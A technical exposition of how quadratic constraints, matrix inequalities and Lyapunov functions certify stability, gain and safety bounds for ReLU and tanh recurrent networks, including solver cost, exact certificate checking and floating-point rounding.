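A proof that uses local limits is valid only if the network stays within them. This can be easy to show for a tanh network with bounded inputs. If h(t) = tanh(h(t−1) + x(t)) starts at 0 and its inputs lie between −1 and 1, the state never leaves [−1, 1], so the argument of tanh never leaves [−2, 2]. For other networks, we may be able to get the limits from interval propagation, or we must establish them as part of the proof.

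If the limits on a ReLU's input exclude zero, no inequality is needed, because the sector shrinks to a single line, [1, 1] or [0, 0].

### One weight per neuron

A layer of n neurons gives n sector inequalities. We can multiply each by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up:

Σ λᵢ (zᵢ − αvᵢ)(βvᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0

If Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights, this is again a single quadratic form in v and z, which are now vectors. Its matrix has block rows (−2αβΛ, (α + β)Λ) and ((α + β)Λ, −2Λ). Gu and colleagues also let each neuron have its own α and β.

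Adding the inequalities with free weights loses no information, because setting all but one weight to zero recovers each original inequality. These weights, the multipliers, enter the matrix linearly, so finding them is still a semidefinite program. A stability proof adds this non-negative sum to the change in hᵀPh and shows that the total is negative, which means the change itself is negative.

### Neurons that share one function

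The sum above would hold just as well if every neuron had a different activation function from the same sector. In a typical RNN they all have the same one, so the pairs (v₁, z₁) and (v₂, z₂) of two neurons are two points on one graph, and the slope inequality applies between them:

(z₁ − z₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (z₁ − z₂)) ≥ 0

Suppose the inputs of two neurons are 1 and 0.8. The sector [0, 1] allows any z₁ from 0 to 1 and any z₂ from 0 to 0.8, so z₁ − z₂ can be anywhere from −0.8 to 1. The new inequality restricts the difference to between 0 and 0.2. For instance, it excludes z₁ = 0.2 and z₂ = 0.7, which satisfy both sector inequalities although no increasing function could produce them.

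A matrix of multipliers Q collects all these inequalities in the form

zᵀQ(v − z) ≥ 0.

This holds for every doubly hyperdominant Q, which means that its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and that each of its rows and columns has a sum of zero or more. The two-neuron case shows where these conditions come from. If Q has rows (a, −b) and (−b, d), then

zᵀQ(v − z) = (a − b) z₁(v₁ − z₁) + (d − b) z₂(v₂ − z₂) + b (z₁ − z₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (z₁ − z₂)).

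The right side contains the two sector inequalities and the inequality between the neurons, with weights a − b, d − b and b. These weights are all nonnegative if Q is doubly hyperdominant.

Q doesn't have to be symmetric. When the slopes lie between 0 and 1, neither φ(v) nor v − φ(v) decreases as v increases, so sorting the neurons by input also sorts both lists of values. The rearrangement inequality then covers the remaining cases, because it guarantees that multiplying matching entries of two lists in the same order and adding the products gives at least as large a total as any other pairing. Vahedi Noori and colleagues credit the constraint to a 1971 monograph by Willems.

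For an odd function such as tanh, the point (−v₂, −z₂) also lies on the graph, so each pair of neurons satisfies another inequality, with sums in place of the differences.

The number of multipliers rises from n to about n². Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, tested whether the extra multipliers were worth including for feed-forward networks. Linking neurons in the same layer did not improve their bounds, but linking neurons in different layers improved them considerably, especially in deep networks. In an RNN, the counterpart of linking different layers is linking activations at different time steps, which requires inequalities on whole signals.

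### What only ReLU satisfies

ReLU is a corner case among functions with slopes in [0, 1], since its slope is always exactly 0 or exactly 1. Three facts describe it completely:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ v,  z(z − v) = 0.

The equation says that z is either 0 or v, and the two inequalities say that it is the larger of them. Write r = z − v for the gap between output and input, which equals ReLU(−v). For each neuron, z and r are both non-negative and at least one of them is zero. The product of any two non-negative numbers is non-negative, so for any neurons i and j

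zᵢzⱼ ≥ 0,  rᵢrⱼ ≥ 0,  zᵢrⱼ ≥ 0,  and zᵢrᵢ = 0.

A weighted sum of these is a valid constraint if the weights on the inequalities are non-negative. The weights on the equations can have either sign. In matrix form, the family is

rᵀQ₁r + zᵀQ₂z + 2zᵀQ₃r ≥ 0,

where only the diagonal of Q₃ may contain negative entries.

These products settle the earlier example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where the slope limits alone give a gain bound of 2 instead of 1. The inequality between the two neurons doesn't help, since it allows z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, which gives y = 2x. With the ReLU facts, z₁² = xz₁ and z₂² = −xz₂, so

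y² = z₁² + z₂² − 2z₁z₂ = xy − 2z₁z₂ ≤ xy.

Therefore |y| ≤ |x|, which is the exact answer. On a small recurrent network with two ReLUs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtained gain bounds of 14.22 from the slope constraints and 4.017 from the ReLU constraints.

The ReLU family makes the doubly hyperdominant multipliers redundant. Since v − z = −r, the expression zᵀQ(v − z) equals −zᵀQr. Its diagonal terms contain zᵢrᵢ and vanish, and its off-diagonal terms are already in the family. The conditions on row and column sums are therefore unnecessary for ReLU.

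### Copositive multipliers

Non-negative weights on the products are sufficient for a valid constraint but not necessary. Stacking r and z gives a vector of length 2n with no negative entries, so any matrix Q for which xᵀQx ≥ 0 whenever x has no negative entries also gives a valid constraint. Such a matrix is called copositive. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not positive definite, but it is copositive because every term of x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂² is non-negative when x₁ and x₂ are.

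Checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. As with verifying ReLU networks, a counterexample is easy to check but can be hard to find. The search can be hard because the quadratic form may take its smallest value with any subset of the vector's entries at zero, and n entries have 2ⁿ subsets.

Solvers therefore use a stricter condition. They look for a Q that is the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a matrix with no negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, and a semidefinite program can search for one. Up to size 4×4, every copositive matrix has this form. From size 5×5 on, some do not. A standard example is the expression

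(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)² − 4(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁),

which is never negative for non-negative x but has no such decomposition.

### The complete set

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues characterised every quadratic constraint of this form that ReLU satisfies in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024; journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, 2025). For one neuron, the general expression is m₁v² + 2m₂vz + m₃z². If v is positive, then z = v and the expression equals (m₁ + 2m₂ + m₃)v². If v is negative, then z = 0 and it equals m₁v². The constraint is therefore valid exactly when neither m₁ nor m₁ + 2m₂ + m₃ is negative.

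The argument for n neurons is the same. Once we fix which inputs are negative, ReLU becomes linear, and the quadratic form depends only on the sizes |v₁|, …, |vₙ|. These can be any non-negative numbers, so the form's n×n matrix must be copositive. The complete set consists of the constraints that meet this condition for all 2ⁿ sign patterns.

In one example, Vahedi Noori and colleagues placed four ReLUs in feedback with a linear system and increased the strength of the feedback. They could prove stability up to a strength of about 0.70 with the smaller family of copositive multipliers and about 1.10 with the complete set. Some of this improvement may come from the solver's stricter condition, which excludes no copositive 4×4 matrices, the size used in the complete set, but can exclude some 8×8 ones, the size used in the smaller family. The computing times for twenty gain bounds were similar,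 at 22 and 17.5 seconds. However, the number of sign patterns grows from 16 with four neurons to more than a million with twenty.

For differences between two runs, the corresponding complete set has 4ⁿ conditions. On a tiny feed-forward network, this set lowered the perturbation bound to 1.182, compared with 1.253 for the standard method, LipSDP. The new bound is practically exact, since it agrees to four decimal places with the largest ratio of output difference to input difference among ten million random pairs of inputs.

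### Why the sign stays open

Even the complete set of constraints cannot distinguish ReLU(v) from min(v, 0). A quadratic form without linear or constant terms takes the same value at (v, z) and (−v, −z), so every constraint that holds on the graph of ReLU also holds on that graph rotated by half a turn about the origin, which is the graph of min(v, 0). Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that no other output satisfies the complete set. The equation zᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) = 0 restricts each neuron's output to 0 or vᵢ, and the products between neurons rule out every combination except ReLU(v) and min(v, 0).

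The constraints apply to each time step separately, so a proof based on them must also cover a network that switches between ReLU and min(v, 0) from one step to the next. Using min(v, 0) at every step would do no harm to a proof of stability or a gain bound, because the result is the ReLU network with the signs of all its signals reversed, which has the same stability and gain. Switching, however, can make a stable network unstable. For example, if a single neuron has a recurrent weight of −2 and no input, its state under ReLU is zero after at most two steps and stays there. With switching, the state can go from 1 to −2, then to 4, then to −8. A proof that relies only on these constraints, one step at a time, therefore cannot show that the ReLU neuron is stable.

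### Adding a constant term

DeepSDP, the semidefinite program in which Fazlyab and colleagues tested the links between neurons, uses quadratic forms in v, z and the number 1. Including the 1 allows linear and constant terms, so z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v can be added directly, each with its own weight. The inequality z ≥ 0 excludes min(v, 0). Bounds on values can also be added. For example, (1 − z)(1 + z) ≥ 0 keeps the output of tanh between −1 and 1, and (v − l)(u − v) ≥ 0 keeps an input between l and u.

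Such linear terms suit safety bounds, but they cannot help to prove that hᵀPh decays to zero from every starting point. Close to the origin, a linear term outweighs every quadratic one, so the total would be positive in some direction unless the solver set the weights of the linear terms to zero.

Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the largest output of random ReLU networks with ten inputs, each of which could vary by 0.2 in either direction. The average bounds were:

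| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.1 | 50.6 |
| 5 | – | 219 | 3,005 |

For two layers, DeepSDP took 8 seconds and the exact method took 26. For five layers, DeepSDP took 165 seconds, while the linear program took almost no time. There are no exact values for networks deeper than two layers, so it isn't clear how much of the growth in DeepSDP's bounds reflects growth in the true values.

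They also applied DeepSDP to a feedback loop in which a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons controls a simple system with two state variables. They looked for a square around the origin that the state cannot leave once inside. The largest they found extended 0.65 in each direction, although the task allowed the state to go as far as 5.

### Constraints made for a given interval

A sector and a limit on the output still describe tanh rather crudely. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, have a computer construct better inequalities for a given interval, in two stages:

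1. Choose sample points on the graph and others off it. Find a quadratic expression in v and z, with linear and constant terms, that is positive at the points on the graph and negative at the others, as far as possible. This is a small convex problem with six unknown coefficients.
2. Prove that the expression is non-negative on the whole graph, since the samples alone guarantee nothing between them. For this, a solver looks for a way to write it in terms of sums of squares, which cannot be negative.

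Because the second stage needs polynomials and tanh is not a polynomial, Khalife and colleagues replace it on [−20, 20] with ten polynomial pieces, each with a proven limit on its error. They require the inequality to hold for every function within those limits. This gives nine constraints, eight from the procedure plus 1 − z² ≥ 0.

They compared these nine constraints with the usual two, the sector [0, 1] and the limit on z, by computing the range of outputs of random feed-forward tanh networks. They averaged over 100 networks for each of 27 combinations of depth, width and number of inputs. The usual constraints gave ranges 38.7% to 94.8% wider, but took 40% to 95% less time. The table shows the results for networks with 40 inputs. It also includes α-CROWN, which ran on a graphics processor. α-CROWN is a linear-bound verifier related to the CROWN used in the film-review tests.

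| Hidden layers × width | Range with usual constraints | Range with α-CROWN | Time, nine constraints | Time, usual constraints | Time, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | +39% | +3% | 1.7 s | 0.4 s | 3.8 s |
| 6 × 16 | +93% | −14% | 6.3 s | 0.8 s | 22 s |
| 2 × 64 | +73% | +19% | 18 s | 2.6 s | 3.3 s |
| 6 × 64 | +84% | +25% | 378 s | 18 s | 22 s |

Percentages are relative to the range from the nine constraints. With only the usual constraints, the quadratic method was much less precise than α-CROWN on these networks. With the nine constraints, it was more precise on the wide networks, but it took about 17 times as long on the largest ones. Its advantage was smaller on a trained aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, where its bounds were about 1.2% tighter than those of α-CROWN.

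For ReLU, the three facts already describe each neuron exactly, so any looseness comes from treating the neurons separately or from poor limits on their inputs. The complete set would address the first problem but is far too large for a whole network. Khalife and colleagues instead divide the neurons into blocks of at most ten and use the smaller family of copositive multipliers within each block. They tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The average width of the range for the first output was:

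| Method | Width |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 373 |
| Exact facts for each neuron | 182 |
| The same, plus blocks of ten | 128 |
| The same, plus tighter limits on each neuron's input | 93 |

The blocks increased the time to compute a single bound from about 8 seconds to 239, whereas α-CROWN needed about 3 seconds for a whole network.

These constraints also work for a loop that runs indefinitely, provided the inputs of the activation functions stay within the interval. Khalife and colleagues applied them to a car suspension whose control force cannot exceed 100 newtons. This limit acts like an activation function that follows its input up to a maximum and then stays flat, and they described it with five constraints. They then computed the smallest ellipsoid in which they could prove the state always remains. It lay entirely inside the one they obtained from a sector, even though they had already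 tightened that sector to the relevant range.

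## One matrix inequality that covers all time

Quadratic constraints limit what the activation functions can do within a single step. To cover every step, the method tracks V(h) = hᵀPh, which measures the size of the state h, and shows that any increase in V must come from the input. The solver finds the positive definite matrix P. Control engineers call V a Lyapunov function, or a storage function if the system has inputs, because it plays the role of stored energy.

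### The dissipation proof

Take one step of a plain RNN without biases, whose activation functions lie in the sector [0, 1]. Write h for the stored state, x for the input, v = Wh + Ux for the vector that enters the activation functions, z = φ(v) for the new state and y = Cz for the output. The aim is to show that

V(z) − V(h) + |y|² − γ²|x|² ≤ 0.

In words, the change in stored energy plus the energy that leaves is at most γ² times the energy that enters.

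This can't hold for arbitrary h, z and x, since a huge z would break it. It only needs to hold when z = φ(v), and the sector constraints capture part of that condition. With the diagonal matrix Λ of multipliers, they give 2zᵀΛ(v − z) ≥ 0. We add this non-negative quantity to the left side and ask for the larger total to be negative. Substituting for v and y turns the total into a quadratic form in h, z and x, with the following matrix L:

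| | h | z | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | −P | WᵀΛ | 0 |
| **z** | ΛW | P − 2Λ + CᵀC | ΛU |
| **x** | 0 | UᵀΛ | −γ²I |

The unknowns P, Λ and γ² all enter linearly, so the requirement that L be negative definite is an LMI. Suppose a solver satisfies it. The rest of the proof takes three steps, which follow the argument that Vahedi Noori and colleagues give for a more general linear box:

1. All eigenvalues of L are below −ε for some small positive ε, so the total is at most −ε(|h|² + |z|² + |x|²). In the real network the constraint term is never negative, and dropping it leaves V(z) − V(h) + |y|² − γ²|x|² ≤ −ε(|h|² + |x|²).
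2. The same inequality holds at every step, because every step uses the same weights. Adding the copies for steps 1 to T cancels every intermediate value of V. What remains is V(h(T)) − V(h(0)) + Σ|y(t)|² + ε Σ|h(t−1)|² ≤ (γ² − ε) Σ|x(t)|².
3. If the input is zero, then ε Σ|h(t−1)|² ≤ V(h(0)) for every T. A sum of squares that stays finite forever must have terms that tend to zero, so the network is stable from every starting state. If instead h(0) = 0, then Σ|y(t)|² ≤ (γ² − ε) Σ|x(t)|², so the gain is less than γ.

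The number of steps T only determines how many copies to add. It does not appear in L, and the conclusion holds for every T at once.

### One neuron, and a stable network that fails

For a single neuron with no input, h(t) = φ(w h(t−1)), the whole search fits on a few lines. Multiplying P by a constant merely rescales the inequality, so we can take V = h². The matrix L then has rows (−1, λw) and (λw, 1 − 2λ). Because its first entry is negative, it is negative definite exactly when its determinant is positive:

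2λ − 1 − λ²w² > 0.

The left side is largest at λ = 1/w², where it equals 1/w² − 1. A suitable weight therefore exists exactly when |w| < 1. (For w = 0, any λ above ½ will do.)

With an input and a recurrent weight of ½, as in the earlier example h(t) = ReLU(½h(t−1) + x(t)), the choice P = 1, λ = 2 and γ = 2 gives the identity

(z² − h²) + (z² − 4x²) + 4z(½h + x − z) = −(h − z)² − (z − 2x)².

The last term on the left is the sector constraint, and the right side is never positive, so the gain is at most 2. No smaller bound is possible for the ReLU, because a constant input of 1 drives the state towards 2, and the output energy approaches four times the input energy as the run gets longer.

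When w = −2, the determinant is 2λ − 1 − 4λ², which is negative for every λ, so the test fails. Yet the ReLU network is stable, since its state reaches zero within two steps.

A better solver would not help, because the function φ(v) = v also lies in the sector [0, 1], and with it the state doubles in size at every step. Any proof that uses only the sector would also have to cover this network, whatever V it used. For tanh, the test is correct not to certify stability, because with w = −2 a tanh neuron that starts anywhere but zero ends up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. The two networks have the same matrix L, but only one is stable.

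A second obstacle in the example is that a quadratic function of h alone would fail even with a perfect description of the ReLU. From a starting state of −1, the network goes to 2 and then to 0, so V = h² rises from 1 to 4 on the first step. A function that also counts the neuron's next output, h² + ReLU(−2h)², falls from 5 to 4 to 0 along the same path. Constraints that link different time steps solve the problem in this example. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) instead describes ReLU exactly, by the same three facts as before, and searches for V among a wider class of functions.

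Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding whether a feedback loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the neural network in it has a single neuron. A semidefinite program takes polynomial time to solve, so unless P = NP, no test of this kind can certify every stable loop.

### Speed of decay and other variations

The proof shows that the state tends to zero but not how fast. Replacing −P by −ρ²P in the top left block of L, with ρ below 1, gives a bound on the rate. Without input, each step then satisfies V(z) ≤ ρ²V(h), so V(h(t)) ≤ ρ²ᵗ V(h(0)). For a fixed ρ the condition is still an LMI, so one can lower ρ until the solver fails. For the single neuron the smallest value is ρ = |w|. This is the true rate for a ReLU with a positive weight, since a positive state shrinks by exactly that factor at each step.

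*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) applies this form of the inequality to a linear system controlled by a neural network. The network has no memory, so the state is that of the controlled system alone. Other quadratic terms give other guarantees. For example, Calafiore and El Ghaoui add the running cost of a control task, discounted over time, to bound the total discounted cost over an infinite run by V at the starting state.

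A finite gain often implies geometric decay, but Boczar and colleagues found that decay rates derived from the gain are usually far too pessimistic, and that it is better to put the rate into the inequality directly. They also point out that the simple change from −P to −ρ²P relies on constraints that hold at every step. For general IQCs, which may hold only in total over the whole run, P need not be positive definite and V may rise during the run.

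### A region the state never leaves

Gain bounds concern total energy, whereas a safety bound concerns the state at each moment. The one-neuron identity already contains one. Dividing it by two and dropping the terms of known sign leaves

z² ≤ ½h² + 2x².

If |h| ≤ 6 and |x| ≤ 3, the right side is at most 18 + 18 = 36, so |z| ≤ 6. A state that starts at zero therefore stays between −6 and 6 forever. The direct argument for this network gave the same upper limit.

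For many neurons, the solver looks for P, Λ and a number α between 0 and 1 such that

V(z) ≤ αV(h) + (1 − α)|x|²/r²,

where r is the largest permitted length of the input. If V(h) ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ r, the right side is at most α + (1 − α) = 1, so V(z) ≤ 1 as well. The set of states with V(h) ≤ 1 is an ellipsoid. The starting state h(0) = 0 lies inside it, so every later state does too. In the one-neuron case, P = 1/36 and α = ½.

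A safety proof then needs only one more calculation, the largest value of the output cᵀh on the ellipsoid, which is √(cᵀP⁻¹c). If outputs of b or more are unsafe and this value is less than b, no run produces an unsafe output at any step.

The ellipsoid can also justify the tighter sectors that hold only on a bounded range. If the arguments of the activation functions stay in that range for every state in the ellipsoid and every permitted input, the tighter constraints apply to the next step. They imply that the next state is also in the ellipsoid, so the same reasoning applies again. This isn't circular, because each step relies only on the previous one and the first state is known.

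Since α multiplies P, the inequality is not linear in all its unknowns. In *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025) try values of the corresponding number in their version on a grid between 0 and 1 and solve one semidefinite program for each. They allow the inputs to fill any region with flat faces, which requires one matrix inequality per corner. Ten inputs with separate limits form a box with 1,024 corners and so need 1,024 inequalities, whereas a limit on the length of the whole input vector needs only one. Once they have P, they bound the outputs by solving a second program with new multipliers, which gives a smaller output region than reusing the first set would.

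### How large the problem gets

In general, L has one row for each state, each neuron and each input. A plain RNN has as many states as neurons, so with 100 neurons and 10 inputs L has 210 rows, regardless of how many steps the network runs. The symmetric matrix P has 100 · 101/2 = 5,050 unknown entries. The diagonal multipliers add 100 unknowns, and γ² adds one. Multipliers that link every pair of neurons would add as many as 10,000.

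The number of rows is rarely the problem. Standard solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the solution through the interior of the allowed region. As Hart (2026) explains in *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming*, each iteration requires solving a new system of linear equations, whose size depends on the number of linear constraints in the solver's standard form. An LMI like this one usually enters that form with one constraint per unknown. If the system is dense, it has the square of that number as entries:

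| Neurons | Rows of L (10 inputs) | Unknowns | Entries in the linear system | Memory at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 66 | 4,356 | 35 kB |
| 100 | 210 | 5,151 | 27 million | 0.2 GB |
| 1,000 | 2,010 | 501,501 | 250 billion | 2 TB |

A laptop can handle a hundred neurons, but this approach cannot handle a thousand, a modest size for a trained RNN, without some special structure. The small example on which Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared ReLU and slope constraints has four states, two neurons and two inputs. With constraints on single time steps only, computing each gain bound took less than half a second.

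First-order methods avoid solving a linear system whose matrix changes at every iteration. Hart implemented one that repeats two main operations. It solves a linear system whose matrix stays the same, so it can do most of that work once. It then computes the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix and sets the negative ones to zero. Each iteration takes much less computation, but first-order methods typically need many more iterations to reach high accuracy, which matters if the result is to serve as a proof.

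Zeros in the matrices can also help. A block-diagonal matrix is positive definite exactly when each of its blocks is. If 100 neurons formed ten groups of ten that did not influence one another, the problem would split into ten small ones, with a total of 550 unknowns in P instead of 5,050. More general patterns of zeros allow a split into overlapping blocks. An unrolled or feed-forward network has such a pattern because each layer connects only to the next. In a plain RNN, W links every neuron to every other, so there are few zeros to exploit. Forcing P to be diagonal still cuts its unknowns from 5,050 to 100. The test remains sound because any P that passes is sufficient, but it may reject networks that would pass with a full P.

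### From a solver's output to a proof

Solvers compute with floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits, and they stop when the remaining errors are small. Even a solver without bugs may therefore return an answer that slightly violates the inequality. Hart wrote the first semidefinite solver with a machine-checked proof of correctness, for which the AI model Claude produced nearly 18,000 lines of proof. The theorem guarantees that when the solver reports success, its solution is approximately feasible, meaning that a matrix that should have no negative eigenvalues may have some below zero, but by no more than a small, known amount. The proof also treats floating-point operations as exact.

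The one-neuron gain bound shows why an approximate solution is not enough. At γ = 2, with P = 1 and λ = 2, the matrix −L has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −2) and (0, −2, 4). A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when Gaussian elimination without row swaps gives only positive pivots (the diagonal entries that remain after each step). Here the pivots are 1, 1 and 0. If the solver returns 2.000001 for λ instead of 2, the last pivot becomes negative and the certificate is invalid.

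This is typical, because the smallest possible γ always lies at the edge of what the inequality allows. A slightly larger γ avoids this. With γ = 2.1 and the same P and λ, the last entry of −L becomes 4.41 and the pivots are 1, 1 and 0.41. Small changes in P and λ now leave the pivots positive, so one can round them to short fractions and redo the elimination exactly. The stored weights need no rounding, because every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. For 210 rows, elimination takes a few million operations on fractions, far less work than the search for P.

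Several published checks follow this pattern and differ in the arithmetic:

- *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) tests whether all principal minors are non-negative, which needs only exact addition and multiplication. (A principal minor is the determinant that remains after deleting some rows and the matching columns.) A matrix with n rows has 2ⁿ − 1 of them, so this suits small matrices. For strict definiteness, n of them are enough.
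- *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) performs the elimination with intervals in place of numbers, so that the true pivots are sure to lie inside the computed ranges.
- *Simulating the quantum switch with quantum circuits is computationally hard* (2024), which needs such a check for a problem in quantum physics, uses a fast floating-point test with a proven allowance for every rounding error. It then shows that the exact matrix is close enough to the tested one.

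The last two succeed only on matrices that are definite by some margin. The interval method cannot even confirm that the zero matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

Certificates that contain equations are harder to repair. The special inequalities for tanh on a fixed interval are proved by writing one polynomial in terms of sums of squares, and the two sides must agree in every coefficient. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) explains that the solver's rounded coefficients do not match exactly. *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* (2013) handles this by rounding them to fractions, projecting these back onto the set where the equations hold, and checking the result with the proof assistant Coq. Khalife and colleagues suggest the same kind of machine-checked proof for their tanh inequalities, or an automated solver that accounts for rounding.

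The certificate for L needs no such projection, since it contains only strict inequalities in freely chosen unknowns. If an engineer later stores the network's weights with fewer digits, the old P and Λ may still pass the elimination test for the new weights, in which case the solver does not need to run again.

### Rounding in the running network

An exact certificate still describes a network that computes with real numbers. The computer that runs it rounds after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the number format and the order of the operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave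 on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed the change.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't close this gap. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified certifier for feed-forward image classifiers that computes with exact fractions. For ordinary trained networks, he found false certificates only for tiny perturbations, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a search at the usual perturbation sizes found none. He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision, the added million leaves fewer digits for the original values, and the rounding errors grow by a factor of about a million. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images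 correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted perturbation that changed the network's answer. The same modification to a network for colour images invalidated 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

In an RNN, rounding errors also feed back into the next step, but a strict certificate limits their effect because we can treat them as one more small input. Suppose we widen the interval for the ReLU neuron with weight ½ and inputs up to 3, moving its upper end from 6 to 6.001. The exact next state is then at most 3.0005 + 3 = 6.0005, which leaves a margin of 0.0005. In single precision, rounding changes a number of this size by at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about two thousand times less than the margin, so the interval holds for the rounded network too, at every step. Each step also halves the earlier errors, which keeps the rounded run within about 5 × 10⁻⁷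 of the exact one. With a recurrent weight of 1, the errors could add up.

Khalife and colleagues do the same for ellipsoids. Let e be the largest rounding error in any entry of the new state, n the number of states, and p and q the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. It is enough to prove that the exact new state satisfies V(z) ≤ 1 − δ, where

δ = n e q (2/√p + n e).

The rounded state then satisfies V ≤ 1. The formula gives a larger δ for long, thin ellipsoids. Suppose n = 100 and the ellipsoid reaches 1 in its longest direction and 0.001 in its shortest, so that p = 1 and q = 10⁶. If e is 10⁻⁷, which is plausible in single precision, δ is about 20 and the requirement cannot be met. In double precision, with e around 10⁻¹⁶, δ is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible. Slides from Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, state that for linear controllers the matrix inequality must still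 hold after adding a term for the noise.

Khalife and colleagues applied this to C code. An engineer annotates the program with the claim that if the state is in the ellipsoid and the input is permitted, one pass through the update leaves the state in the ellipsoid. For a claim about a machine and its controller together, the annotations also include a model of the machine. This model is ghost code, which the proof tools read but the computer never runs, so the controller stays unchanged. Frama-C breaks the claim into small proof tasks and passes them to automatic provers.

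Their largest example was the controller of a small uncrewed aircraft, with 16 states and 10 inputs. Frama-C generated 24 tasks. Twenty were trivial, and the other four took 18 to 65 seconds each. For a hovercraft with four thrusters, they proved that the heading error stays below 14.3 degrees, well within the 30-degree limit up to which their model of the craft is accurate. Both proofs allow for rounding.

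These controllers are all linear, some with coefficients that vary during operation, and none is an RNN. The varying coefficient takes the place of the activation functions in the feedback loop. The framework also admits sector-bounded functions, so a small ReLU network would fit. The proofs have two weak points. First, the proof for one example relies on the definiteness of a 5 × 5 matrix as an axiom, and Khalife and colleagues allow engineers to justify such an axiom by computing eigenvalues numerically. An exact elimination would be safer and hardly more work. Second, they report that the prover for the hardest tasks sometimes fails on claims that are known to be true.

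The library function that computes tanh makes rounding errors of its own, so Murray excludes tanh. The order of operations also matters. A controller on a single processor can add its terms in a fixed order, but parallel hardware may change the order from run to run, and a bound on e must then cover every order that can occur.

Rounding affects some guarantees more than others. An invariant ellipsoid still holds if it has a little slack. A gain bound for a network without biases nearly holds, because rounding errors are mostly proportional to the numbers being rounded and vanish with them, except when those numbers are too small for the format. A perturbation bound does not hold as it stands, because two almost identical inputs can round in different directions. Murray points out that the outputs can then differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. He therefore keeps the bound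 for the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding.

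## Constraints that link different time steps

The ReLU neuron with a recurrent weight of −2 is stable, but constraints that apply to one step at a time cannot prove it. This is because they also allow a neuron that switches between ReLU(v) and min(v, 0) from one step to the next. The real neuron applies the same function at every step, and using this fact in a proof requires an inequality that contains values from different steps.

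Let h be the state at some step, a = ReLU(−2h) the next state and b = ReLU(−2a) the one after that. The ReLU facts give a² + 2ah = 0 and b² + 2ab = 0. They also give ab ≥ 0, because neither a nor b is negative. Over two steps, h² changes by b² − h². We add three terms that are zero or positive in the real network:

−2(b² + 2ab) = 0,  4ab ≥ 0,  −½(a² + 2ah) = 0

The total is

−b² − ½a² − ah − h² = −b² − ½(a + h)² − ½h²,

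which is negative unless h, a and b are all zero. So h² falls by at least half every two steps, and the neuron is stable.

The proof works because of the term 4ab. The inequality ab ≥ 0 rules out a neuron that switches and goes from 1 to a = −2 and then to b = 4. This product links one neuron to itself at two different times, just as the same kind of product linked two neurons within a single step. The proof also allows h² to rise temporarily, because it compares only values that are two steps apart.

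### Several steps as one

Lifting extends this idea to any network. It treats N consecutive steps as one large step and stacks the inputs, outputs and activations of all N steps into long vectors. A network with n neurons then has nN activations per large step, so any constraint that links two neurons can also link activations at two different time steps. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of lifting in which the state, and therefore P, keeps its original size, while in some other forms the state grows with N.

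Lifting is a kind of unrolling in which N is small and fixed. Each block of N steps starts from the state in which the previous block ended, so one matrix inequality still covers runs of any length. The gain bound also holds for the original network, because grouping the steps doesn't change a signal's total energy. Convergence carries over too. If the state at the end of each block tends to zero, so do the states in between, because a few steps can enlarge a state by at most a fixed factor.

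Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested this on a loop with a single activation function. Without outside input, and apart from a remnant of the starting state that halves at every step, the function's argument is

v(t) = −α (2z(t−1) + 1.92z(t−2) + 0.96z(t−3) + …),

where each later coefficient is half the one before. They looked for the largest feedback strength α at which they could prove stability:

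| Steps per block | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope constraints | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ReLU constraints | 0.65 | 0.65 | 4.3 | 33 | 182 |

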